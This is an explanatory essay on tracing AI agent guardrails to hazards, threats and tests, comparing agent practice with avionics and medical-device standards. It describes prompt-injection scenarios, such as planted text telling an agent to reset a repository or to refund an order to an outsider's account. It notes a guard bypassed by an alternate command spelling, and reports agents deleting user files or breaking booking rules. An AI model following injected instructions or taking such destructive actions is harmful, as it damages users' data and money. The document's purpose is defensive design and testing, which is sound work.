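# Tracing AI Agent Guardrails to Hazards and Threat Models

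## Hazards, guardrails and trace links

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as editing files, running commands or issuing refunds. Developers add guardrails, or controls, that block, limit, delay or escalate these actions. Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from a possible harm to the control meant to prevent it, then to a test of that control, and back again. The standards DO-178C and IEC 62304 require makers of avionics and medical-device software, respectively, to keep such links. It is an open question whether agent developers should do the same, and it comes up in practice whenever someone wants to remove a guardrail.

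Suppose an engineer inherits a coding agent with a small program that checks every command the agent tries to run and blocks `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. There is no note of who added the program or why, and it sometimes gets in the way. May the engineer delete it?

The program is real, though its author did keep notes. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of running three agent tools on one personal repository. The guard exists because an agent there once ran the command in the middle of an interrupted update and wiped uncommitted notes. To find out whether past fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed the incident in throwaway copies on a newer model, three times with the guard and three times without. In all six runs, the agent saved the notes to a separate file first and never tried the command. Because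 the agent never reached the dangerous command, the replay cannot show whether the guard is still needed. The question is therefore hard to answer even with the reason for the guard on record, and without that record the engineer would not know which incident to replay.

Most written instructions seem to have no recorded reason. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories and found a recorded reason for 0.9% of them. The files more than tripled in length over their lifetimes, and the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this partly to the difficulty of testing which instructions are still needed. Two instructions may guard against the same failure, so that removing either one alone looks harmless but removing both brings the failure back. A maintainer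 who knows the reason for an instruction has only that to check. One who doesn't would have to test combinations of instructions, and a file of *n* instructions has 2ⁿ of them, or about 550 billion for the median file of 39. Nobody tests that way, so people leave the old instructions in place.

A lower-stakes case shows why it helps to know the reason for a rule. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the published instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, forbade mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Outsiders could only guess why. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a training reward for a "nerdy" personality had favoured creature metaphors, the habit had spread, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The rule can therefore be removed once a model has been trained without the reward and no longer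 has the habit. Knowing the reason matters more when a rule protects somebody's files.

### How an agent works and where guardrails sit

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out actions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text or with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness executes the call and adds the output to the model's next input, and the model replies again. Because the harness executes every action, code in the harness can block any of them.

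The easiest place to put a guardrail is the prompt, with a sentence such as "never discard uncommitted work", but the model may not comply. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, warns that the agent's file of standing instructions reaches the model as context, not enforced configuration, and that any constraint that must hold belongs in a mechanism such as a permission rule. In a small test, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that one older model overestimated time in two out of three runs both with and without a written rule against inflated estimates.

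The reset guard runs at the tool call, between the model's request and its execution. How well a check works there depends on its input. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that a general command-line tool passes the harness a single string, in the same form for every action, whereas a dedicated tool passes typed arguments that code can inspect. The reset guard had only the string. It missed `git -C <path> reset --hard`, where an option separates the two words it searched for, and it blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted the forbidden command.

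Further out, a sandbox encloses the whole process, and the operating system limits which files and networks the agent can reach, whatever command it writes. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) tested a sandbox enforced in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox does not need to parse commands, but it cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted deletions inside the folders it leaves open.

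That judgement may fall to a person. Anthropic suggests user confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. This safeguard is weak when users don't pay attention. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites Anthropic's engineering blog as reporting that users approve 93% of permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user complaints, including one about an agent that repeatedly deleted configuration files while the user approved each deletion without reading the prompt.

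Products differ widely in how many of these places they use. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that some have essentially no safety controls while others have several layers. Claude Code has three layers of permissions that interact. For example, when a background agent cannot show its user a permission prompt, the harness refuses the action instead.

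### Symbolic and neural guardrails

A symbolic guardrail is ordinary program code, such as a check that a refund does not exceed a limit. A neural guardrail relies on the judgement of a trained model, such as a second language model that decides whether each proposed command is safe. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, prefer symbolic guardrails wherever they apply, because only code can rule an action out. Their example is an airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the prompt prohibited this but no code enforced the rule. Better models reduce such violations but do not eliminate them. On the benchmark containing that agent, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%.

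Code can only check what somebody can specify, though. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that some threats need a model as judge because rules cannot decide them. It also concedes that trained classifiers perform worse on unfamiliar inputs and fail against simple evasions.

The difference between deterministic and neural guardrails matters for traceability mostly in testing. A deterministic check gives the same result each time it receives the same input, so one test shows how it handles that input. Testing a neural guardrail measures a catch rate, and the link from the guardrail to its test should include that rate, the inputs used and the model version.

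### From harm to test

The words that a trace record connects are everyday words with narrower meanings. The reset guard can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | In the reset case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss or damage that somebody suffers | The user loses the notes for good |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it | The notes exist only as uncommitted changes, and the agent can run commands that discard them |
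| Threat | A possible attacker, with a route and an aim | An outsider plants "reset the repository" in a file the agent will read |
| Requirement | A statement of what the system must or must not do | The agent must not discard uncommitted changes without the user's consent |
| Control | A mechanism that enforces the requirement | The program that refuses the command |
| Test | A check that fails if the control stops working | A script that attempts the reset in a throwaway copy |

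Writing down the requirement shows that the control is too narrow. The requirement covers every way of discarding changes, but the control covers only one spelling of one command. A test that tried only that spelling would pass without revealing the gap.

Simple tests can be useful. *Distributing Security Controls* used basic probes to check whether a control worked at all, with known payloads and planted marker strings to make the outcome unambiguous. Even so, the testers needed a "mixed" result besides pass and fail for cases such as an agent that ignored a malicious instruction but repeated it on screen, where another program might read and follow it.

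Safety engineers start from hazards, and security engineers start from threats, which they set out in a threat model. They often arrive at the same control. For example, Hong and colleagues give the rule that refunds above $50 require approval. The same wording covers a fraudster who tries to get around the rule and an agent that breaks it by mistake. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, likewise draws on earlier work in which danger came from both malicious instructions and the agent's own choice of arguments or order of steps.

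A control may therefore need two links, one to the accident and one to the attack. Suppose a newer model never resets a repository by mistake. An engineer who had recorded only the accident would think the guard was safe to delete, but a planted instruction may still cause a reset. The two links also need different tests, because an attacker will try spellings of the command that a careless agent would not.

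### Tracing in both directions

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *traceability* broadly as a "discernible association among two or more logical entities", such as requirements, system elements and verifications. The software-engineering vocabulary that the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE issued jointly in 2010 also includes a narrower definition, the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The inherited reset guard does not meet this narrower definition, even if it works perfectly.

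A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, and engineers usually keep these links in a table. To trace forward, an engineer starts from a hazard and finds the requirement that addresses it, the control that enforces the requirement and the test that exercises the control. To trace backward, the engineer starts from a control or a test and finds the reason for it. NASA's rule *SWE-052* requires tracing in both directions. For Class D software, NASA drops the links from requirements to design and from design to code, but keeps the links to hazards and to verification.

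A reader of such a table can find four kinds of defect:

- An *orphaned control* has no recorded hazard, threat or requirement behind it, like the reset guard without its note.
- An *uncovered hazard* has no control: a team records that its agent might delete files while tidying a folder, and links nothing to the entry.
- An *untested control* has no test that would fail if it stopped working. A rule that denies access to secret files could be one, and a user complaint in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes Claude Code silently ignoring such rules.
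- A *stale link* was right once. Anthropic built an agent that cleared its model's context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early when space ran short; with Opus 4.5 the habit was gone, and a link from that habit to the resets would now be wrong.

NASA wants the project team and its assurance staff to discuss each orphan and, if they find it necessary, add the missing source to the record. None of the four is an instruction to delete an orphan.

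### Execution traces are something else

In writing about agents, "trace" often means a log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that record what an agent read, which tools it called and what came back during a run. Traceability in the engineering sense concerns design rather than the events of a run, and most of its content exists before the agent has run.

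Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's session logs show that the program containing the reset guard stopped 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to overwrite a shared history by force. They do not record why anyone wanted those commands stopped, or whether the six deletions that went through should have. A guard that never fires is even harder to interpret, because it may be obsolete or broken, or the rare event it exists for may not have happened yet. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a tool's output, as recorded in the logs, can influence an agent's decision without justifying it.

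### How much to record

The strictest position is that every guardrail should link to a hazard or threat and to a test, as in flight software. The argument is that a reason takes one line to write when the control is added but may be impossible to recover a year later. Chakrabarti's experiments support part of this argument. In simulated tasks, one model repeatedly revised another's instructions. After 51 rounds, the instruction sets with recorded reasons were 1.4% larger than a reference set and those without were 211.3% larger, while both met 44% of the hidden constraints. In a small trial on real repositories, compliance was 44.2% with recorded reasons and 37.6% without. But the simulated constraints were matters like word counts and paragraph breaks, where a wrong deletion hurts nobody. Chakrabarti advises keeping safety-relevant instructions out of automated deletion altogether.

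A middle position is to require the full chain only where it is feasible or where mistakes would have serious consequences. Hong and colleagues do not argue for trace tables, but their findings are the best support for the feasibility condition. The few benchmarks they found with verifiable requirements all concerned agents for a single domain, such as airline bookings, where someone can list the tasks and tools. There is no such list for a general coding agent. Anthropic's criterion of reversibility is a workable start for judging which mistakes are serious. Under it, developers would trace the controls on payments and deletions but not the style rules. NASA's classes are a precedent for this kind of grading. However, a general agent with a command line can take actions with serious consequences by routes that nobody listed.

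Another view is that the hours spent on tracing would do more good in testing and containment. A sandbox limits damage whether or not anyone recorded why it is there, and replaying old failures is quick and inexpensive. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main replay sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. A trace table is also documentation, and documentation goes out of date. In that repository, stale documentation made up 48 of 118 recorded failures, although 35 of those came from a single day of auditing. One pass by the best of three auditing models found only about half of the known stale statements. This is the strongest evidence here against tracing everything, although it comes from one person's files.

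The record is still needed. A sandbox will not stop a refund that the agent makes through a tool it has permission to use, and replaying a failure requires a stored account of it, which amounts to a trace link. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, who did the replays, wants each rule to list the model version that prompted it and the date of its next test.

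## What avionics and medical-device rules require

Companies that write software for airliners have worked under some version of DO-178 since 1982. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only one, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. A company that takes this route has to follow it in every applicable respect. Makers of medical devices use the standards ISO 14971 to manage a device's risks and IEC 62304 to develop its software. Some of these rules would suit agent guardrails well, but at least one would be dangerous to copy without thinking.

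### One requirement in an aircraft

The chain begins outside DO-178C, with a system safety assessment. Safety engineers list the ways in which each function of the aircraft could fail and rate the worst effect. Take the thrust reversers, which turn engine exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. In a simplified example, the engineers rate deployment in flight as catastrophic and write a system requirement that forbids it. The software team then works downwards:

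1. A high-level requirement states what the software must do: command deployment only when sensors on both main landing gears report weight on the wheels.
2. A low-level requirement is detailed enough to program from: permit deployment only if both signals are valid and have read "on ground" for three consecutive cycles.
3. The source code implements the low-level requirement.
4. Tests check the compiled program against both requirements, for instance by setting one sensor to "in the air" and expecting a refusal.

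The team records a link at each step. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a guide to what changed in the current version, notes that these links must now run in both directions. A reviewer can follow them down from a requirement to confirm that the team has implemented all of it, or up from a three-cycle counter in the code to the crash it helps to prevent. The links continue through testing, from requirement to test case, test procedure and result, so a planned test that nobody ran shows up as a gap.

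The severity of the worst failure determines the software level, which determines how many objectives the team must meet. Some objectives require an independent check, done by someone who did not write the item being checked.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some occupants, or a crew that can no longer cope | 69 | 18 |
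| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The largest increase in objectives is from Level D to Level C, which adds low-level requirements. A Level D team must still trace its high-level requirements to the system requirements, but it need not submit low-level requirements or source code as evidence. Pothon explains that this makes it easier to use bought-in components, whose vendors often do not share such material. From Level B to Level A, the number of objectives rises by only two, but the number of independent checks rises by twelve. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the safety argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. In that reconstruction, everything Level A adds to Level B concerns confidence in the evidence.

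### Requirements that arise during design

The high-level requirement for the reverser did not include the three cycles. A designer added them, perhaps because the sensors flicker when the wheels first touch the runway. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement because it specifies behaviour beyond that in the higher-level requirements.

Suppose the designer also decides that if the two sensors disagree for more than two seconds, the software will lock the reversers until the next restart. A programmer would see this as sensible handling of a broken sensor, but a safety engineer may notice that an aircraft with one broken sensor could now land on a short, wet runway with no reversers. DO-178C therefore requires the software team to send each derived requirement, and the reason for it, to the people who run the system safety assessment. According to Pothon, the current version explicitly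 requires the reason. It also classes a requirement that has a parent as derived if it adds behaviour the parent doesn't mention, so a link to a parent doesn't prove that the parent justifies everything in the child.

This return path is important because, as Holloway and Graydon point out, DO-178C aims at correct software, which is not necessarily safe. Correct software is safe only if its requirements eventually include everything that safety needs, and they can do so only if someone with a view of the whole aircraft sees what the designers added.

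Agent developers often make such additions. Claude Code's automatic refusals for background agents are a reasonable design decision, but a refusal halfway through a database migration might leave the data in two formats. Under DO-178C, the engineer who wrote the refusal would have to pass it to someone responsible for assessing its effect on the database.

### Code without a requirement

DO-178C also has a method for finding code that can't be traced to a requirement. The team writes tests from the requirements, never from the code, and then measures which parts of the code those tests ran. This measurement, called structural coverage, is stricter for more critical software levels.

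Suppose the code deploys the reverser only if the left sensor, the right sensor and the throttle position all permit it. Level C requires statement coverage, and a single test with all three conditions true will run every line. Level B adds decision coverage, which also requires a test in which the reverser does not deploy. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. For *n* conditions joined by "and", the minimum is *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

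Now suppose that no test ever runs one branch of the program, which opens the reversers for maintenance. NASA's software handbook gives four possible explanations, and the team has to find out which one applies:

- The requirement is missing. Mechanics need the branch but nobody wrote that down, so the team writes the requirement and, if it is a derived one, sends it to the safety assessment.
- The test is missing. The requirement exists, and the team writes a test for it.
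- The branch is dead code, left over from an older engine, and the software does not need it. The team removes it.
- The branch is deactivated code. It serves another model of the aircraft, and the team has switched it off on purpose in this one.

Dead code and deactivated code may look identical in a coverage report, but deactivated code is included deliberately and traces to requirements, while dead code is there by mistake. Pothon notes that the team must plan for deactivated code early and build a mechanism that prevents anyone from switching it on by accident. The current version also includes a wider category, extraneous code, which covers any code added by mistake, including code that can still run. The team may leave extraneous code in the source files only if it shows that the code is absent from the compiled program and has procedures to keep it out of later releases.

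However, coverage does not detect missing code. If the programmer forgets the right-hand sensor, the tests can still run 100% of the existing code. Only a test written from the requirement, with the right-hand sensor reading "in the air", will catch the omission.

The engineer who inherited the guard against `git reset --hard` faces much the same puzzle as the team with the maintenance branch, but avionics practice would be a bad guide to what to do by default. Unexplained code in an aircraft is suspect because it might do something nobody wants, so removing it is usually the cautious choice. A guardrail exists to block actions, so removing an unexplained one may be reckless. The maintainer should assume that the guardrail has a requirement missing from the records until a search for it has failed.

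### One hazardous situation in a medical device

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. ISO 14971 uses "hazard" for the potential source of harm, here the drug, and "hazardous situation" for the circumstances that expose somebody to it. The manufacturer might list, as one hazardous situation, a patient connected to a pump that runs at ten times the prescribed rate. It then estimates how severe and how probable the harm is, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and chooses a control if it isn't. Safer design takes priority, followed by protective devices, then warnings and training.

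IEC 62304 takes the chain into the software. For this pump the record might look as follows:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | The pump runs at ten times the prescribed rate |
| Software item | The module that reads the keypad |
| Software cause | The module misses a decimal point when the nurse types quickly, so 5.0 becomes 50 |
| Risk control measure | The pump refuses any rate above a stored maximum for the drug |
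| Verification | A test enters 50 for a drug with a maximum of 20 and expects a refusal |

The row for the software cause is worth copying. The limit only catches the result of the fault in the keypad module and does not repair the module. If a later release fixes the module, an engineer can see from the record that one reason for the limit has gone, and can check whether others remain, such as a nurse misreading the prescription. A developer who swaps in a newer model needs the same information to work out which guardrails are no longer necessary.

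ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that each control is in the product and that it reduces the risk. The test in the table shows only whether the limit is there. If nurses have learned to select "other drug", which has no stored maximum, whenever the pump refuses a rate, the limit will pass its test every time but prevent very few overdoses. The manufacturer can discover this only by watching people use the pump. Permission prompts fail in the same way when users approve them without reading them.

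Controls can also cause harm. For example, the rate limit may block an unusually high dose that a patient needs immediately. ISO 14971 therefore requires the manufacturer to check whether each control creates a new hazardous situation or increases a risk already listed. A new hazardous situation gets its own entry and may need its own control. The reset guard blocked a documentation edit, which would also have required an entry, though a trivial one.

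IEC 62304 scales the required work by software class, from A (least) to C (most), the reverse of the order in avionics. Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, Class B software could contribute to a lesser injury, and Class A software cannot contribute to any unacceptable risk. The standard requires the chain in the table only for Classes B and C. A manufacturer can lower the class by adding a control outside the software, such as a valve that physically limits the flow. For AI agents, a sandbox is a close equivalent of such a control.

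### Tracing threats to tests

ISO 14971 was built around accidents. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, issued guidance in February 2026 that recommends a separate security risk assessment for attacks, alongside the safety one. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit cybersecurity information before selling them.

The manufacturer starts with a threat model of the device and everything it connects to. The FDA recommends assuming, for instance, that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages. For the infusion pump, an attacker might record a genuine command to raise the rate and send it again an hour later. The manufacturer enters this threat in the risk assessment, chooses a control, perhaps a serial number on each command so that the pump rejects repeats, and tests it by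 replaying a recorded command. In its report to the FDA, the manufacturer should trace the links between the threat model, the risk assessment, the tests and a list of all software components, including those from other suppliers. With that list, the manufacturer can tell which devices are affected when somebody finds a flaw in a shared component.

24x7, a trade magazine about hospital equipment, lists the tests that the FDA recommends: security requirements verification, threat mitigation testing, vulnerability testing and penetration testing. Requirements verification shows that the serial numbers are there, and mitigation testing shows whether they prevent a replay. In a penetration test, someone attacks the pump by any route they can think of, which may turn up a threat that the threat model left out.

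The FDA separates security risk assessment from safety risk assessment for two reasons: the possible harms differ, and so do the methods for estimating risk. Manufacturers cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from past data, so they rate how easily someone could exploit a weakness. But each assessment has to account for the other, because a control for one kind of risk may create the other kind. For example, a password on an infusion pump keeps intruders out but might delay a nurse in an emergency.

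The FDA also warns that security controls may become less effective as new methods of attack appear. A trace link can therefore become outdated even if the device does not change, and a team that reviews its links only when it changes its own code would miss this.

Effort again depends on risk. In the FDA's example, a simple thermometer with no connections needs few security controls and little documentation, but the same thermometer in a safety-critical control loop or on a network needs considerably more. The FDA rates security risk separately from ordinary software risk, since a device can rank high on one and low on the other. The same is true of agents. An agent that summarises incoming email can do little accidental harm if its only other tool sends replies, but anyone can send it instructions.

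### Hazards that nobody listed

A complete set of links shows that the team dealt with every hazard on its list, but not that the list is complete. Holloway and Graydon observe that if the system requirements overlook a dangerous state, a team that follows DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements. They also found no objective in DO-178C that directly requires proof that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Misjudging severity does similar damage, because software whose failure would be catastrophic has to meet 26 objectives instead of 71 if someone assigns it to Level D. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of misjudged severity.

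The medical standards have the same limit. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to confirm that they have considered the risks from all *identified* hazardous situations. It also requires them to collect reports once the device is in use, which implies that the initial list of hazardous situations will be incomplete. Penetration tests and field reports can add entries, but neither can show that the list is complete.

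### What decades of use can show

Flying is very safe, but no comparison isolates how much of that safety comes from tracing software requirements. The companies that trace them also use independent reviewers, coverage measurements, strict version control, redundant hardware and trained pilots.

DO-178C has a test for this kind of evidence. A company may seek credit for a component because it has run for years without trouble. According to Pothon, the company must then show that the component's configuration was known, that the old environment resembles the new one, that changes during that time do not undermine the record, and that somebody collected the problems systematically. By the same test, tracing has a long enough record, but that record comes from an environment very unlike that of agents, and nobody has observed tracing separately from the practices around it.

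Long use is some evidence in a rule's favour. It shows that companies can meet the rule and still ship products, and it reflects a considered judgement by people who bear the cost. When industry and regulators revised the standard between 2005 and 2011, they held that its basic principles had proved their worth, and they set out to clarify it "without raising the bar". That judgement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee also had instructions to keep the new version compatible with the old one, so dropping a central practice was never really an option.

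The same committee tried to write down the reason for every objective in the standard. According to Holloway and Graydon, members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed little about why, and even less about why an objective applied at one level and not another. Pothon adds that the rationale arrived too late to settle the debates about the text. Even with the published supporting material, Holloway and Graydon often could not find a stated reason why a set of objectives should be enough, and they concluded that such reasons are difficult and perhaps often impossible to recover afterwards. DO-178C demands a reason for every derived requirement, yet many of its own rules, like the inherited reset guard, lack a clear recorded reason. I think this is better evidence for writing reasons down early than the safety record of airliners, because it shows directly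 what happens when experts try to do it late.

### How well the analogy fits agents

DO-178C takes its requirements from a separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon caution that adopting DO-178C alone would not serve software communities well if their developers write their own requirements. Agent developers are such a community, so they would have to set up the hazard analysis first. Nobody can list the functions of a general coding agent and rate the failure of each, because it does whatever its user asks, whereas the controller of a thrust reverser has one job. A single-domain agent, such as the airline-booking agent that Hong and colleagues discuss, is a better candidate for this analysis.

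A bigger obstacle is that a model learns its behaviour. A reviewer can trace the three-cycle counter to a requirement, but no requirement specifies an individual weight in a neural network. Structural coverage doesn't help either, because a single input exercises almost all the code that runs a network. Full coverage therefore reveals very little about what the network will do with the next input.

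Aviation regulators are working on a substitute. In an outline of its current work for a September conference, EASA (2026), the European regulator, described a proposed rule on trustworthy AI and a proposed third issue of its guidance on machine learning. Its approach has applicants define the operating conditions in which a learned component must perform, and adds assurance of the learning process, attention to human factors and measures against the remaining risk. The proposal is meant to maintain aviation's current level of safety while meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for a later extension. Aviation therefore has no finished rule for the kind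 of language model at the centre of an agent.

The harness around the model, by contrast, is ordinary code. A permission check has a requirement, an implementation and a test, and its developer could trace it much as an avionics team would. DO-178C offers a precedent for concentrating the effort there. It describes architectures that limit the effects of failures, including partitions that keep one piece of software from disturbing another and monitors that watch for unsafe behaviour. Pothon notes that even at Level D, where most design evidence is no longer required, the team must verify that the partitions work. The equivalent for an agent is to require little documentation of the model and a great deal of the sandbox.

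DO-178C lets a team verify a configuration file separately from the program that reads it, provided the team has shown that the program handles every permitted value and withstands malformed files. A list of commands that an agent may run could meet that condition, but a prompt could not, because it has no permitted range of values and nobody can show that the model handles every possible prompt. A prompt therefore belongs with the model, even though it is stored in a file next to the permission settings, and the analogy with avionics software fits the model poorly, though it fits the harness well.

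Agents may also change more often than avionics software. The FAA expects a company that modifies approved software to analyse the impact of the change and repeat verification where the analysis shows it is needed. The revision of DO-178 took more than six years. An agent's developer may change prompts and tools every week, and the model's supplier may replace the model on its own schedule.

Regulators in both industries can approve some changes in advance. Under DO-178C, a company can agree with the authority before certification that users may alter part of the software within set limits. Users can then make those changes without further review, but the mechanism that protects the rest of the software must meet the same level as the software it protects. For devices that use machine learning, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, on which it issued final guidance in December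 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes its planned changes to the model, how it will test each one and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

An agent developer could do this without a regulator by deciding in advance which guardrail tests a new model has to pass and which changes are large enough to reopen the hazard analysis. Replays like Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's are quick enough to run every week, but a hazard analysis needs people who know the system and have time to think about it. The plan therefore has to specify when a new tool or kind of user justifies bringing them together.

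## Which gaps a trace table reveals and which it hides

To decide which guardrail tests a new model has to pass, a developer needs to know which guardrails have tests and what each guardrail is for. A short script can find this out from a trace table, but it can also give a good score to a badly protected agent.

### Searching the table

A trace table consists of three sets and the links between them. *H* is the set of recorded hazards, which here includes threats from attackers. *C* is the set of controls, and *T* is the set of tests. *M* is the set of links (*h*, *c*), each recording that control *c* should prevent hazard *h*. *V* is the set of links (*c*, *t*), each recording that test *t* exercises control *c*. Requirements would normally link hazards to controls, but the example below is small enough to omit them.

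| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncovered hazards | Every *h* in *H* for which no *c* has (*h*, *c*) ∈ *M* |
| Orphaned controls | Every *c* in *C* for which no *h* has (*h*, *c*) ∈ *M* |
| Untested controls | Every *c* in *C* for which no *t* has (*c*, *t*) ∈ *V* |
| Share of hazards with a tested control | The number of *h* for which some *c* and *t* have (*h*, *c*) ∈ *M* and (*c*, *t*) ∈ *V*, divided by the size of *H* |

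Suppose an online shop runs an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Its table has five hazards, six controls and three tests:

| Hazard | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the refund goes to the wrong account | G1: the account must match the one that paid | T1 |
| H2: the refund is over the limit | G2: a person must approve anything above $50 | T2 |
| H3: the agent reveals another customer's data | G3: a privacy filter on outgoing messages | none |
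| H4: text planted by an outsider triggers a refund | G4: a classifier that looks for injected instructions | T4 |
| H5: the agent refunds the same order twice | none | none |
| none | G5: an old list of forbidden keywords | none |
| none | G6: a sandbox for a tool the shop has removed | none |

H5 is uncovered, G5 and G6 are orphaned, and G3, G5 and G6 are untested. Four of the five hazards have a control, and three have a tested control.

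H5 is the most useful of these results because it is easy to fix. A few lines of code can block a second refund for the same order number, and a test can send the same refund twice. Someone can write the missing test for G3 by reading H3. Nobody can write a proper test for G5 yet, because nobody knows what the keyword list should stop.

These queries don't find stale links. G6 shows up as an orphan only because someone deleted the old tool's hazard from the list along with the tool. If the hazard had stayed, G6 would still be linked to it, and the orphan search would miss it. If the team records when someone last checked each link, a script can flag every link whose control or tool has changed since. A person still has to review the flagged links, and the script misses links that new attack methods have invalidated.

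### Switching the controls off

The query for untested controls only checks whether each control has a test on record. That test might still pass if the control stopped working. To find out, the team makes a copy of the agent with a fake payment service, switches off one control and reruns that control's test, which should now fail.

With G1 off, the refund reaches the wrong account and T1 fails. With G2 off, an $80 refund goes through without approval and T2 fails. With G4 off, T4 still passes. T4 hides an instruction in an order note telling the agent to refund the order to an outsider's account, then checks that no money has moved. G1 refuses that refund because the account doesn't match, so T4 tests G1 rather than G4. Only two of the five hazards, H1 and H2, have a control whose test works.

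A better T4 would plant an instruction to refund $40 to the customer's own account for goods the customer has kept. G1 and G2 would both allow that refund. But the model might ignore the instruction, and then the test would pass for a different wrong reason. The newer model in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, for example, never tried the dangerous command. The team can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a script that follows every instruction it receives, so that only the classifier can stop the refund.

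This is a version of mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s in which programmers break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, used an extreme form that removes the whole body of a method, the basic unit of a Java program. In their example, a test adds 6 to a counter that starts at zero and checks that the result is even. The test runs every line of the code, but it still passes if the adding method does nothing, because zero is also even. They called methods like this pseudo-tested. Across 14 open-source projects, they judged the proportion of pseudo-tested methods acceptable for tests of one small unit, but not for tests that ran large parts of the system at once. T4 is the second kind of test because it runs the whole agent.

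The problem is common in ordinary software. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) found pseudo-tested methods in all 21 projects it examined, and *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a median of 10.1% across 19 projects. But not all of these methods may be worth fixing. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of them with the developers, who thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests.

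Guardrails should be judged by a different standard. Niedermayr and colleagues put methods that validate inputs, as guardrails do, in a low-severity group because a program runs much the same without them. The refund agent would keep answering customers without G4, possibly a little faster, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

Experiments on agents support this. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 versions of ten multi-agent systems, with one deliberate change in each version. For example, the agent that answers general questions in one airline system may not change seat bookings, and one change lifted that restriction. The researchers ran three test suites that imitate common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample and a suite that checks whether tasks get done. Because model outputs vary between runs, they ran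 every test three times and used the majority result.

Of the 177 changes that could let a forbidden tool call through, the three suites caught between 40% and 56%. Tests can miss such a change because an agent with a new permission only sometimes uses it, and a customer's question gets the same answer whether or not the agent could also have changed the booking. The suites caught only 19% to 28% of the changes that deleted a restriction without adding the tool to the agent's permitted list. Those deletions let no forbidden call through by themselves, because the agent still lacked permission to use the tool, but they left the system with one barrier instead of two.

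The three suites are simple stand-ins that Kahani and Bagherzadeh built, and all the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The remedy, a fourth suite that directly asked each agent to use each tool forbidden to it, probably does carry over. This suite caught every change, but that was guaranteed because the scoring counted only changes that at least one of its tests could detect. It was also large, with 403 test targets, of which 248 were forbidden pairings of an agent and a tool. A team with many agents could start with the forbidden tools that move money or delete data.

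A single pass or fail reveals little about a neural guardrail, so the team has to compare rates with it on and off. Suppose that 184 of 200 planted instructions fail to trigger a refund with the G4 classifier on, and 150 fail with it off because the model doesn't follow them or another control blocks the refund. G4 then accounts for 34 of the 184, but someone who tested only with G4 on would credit it with all of them.

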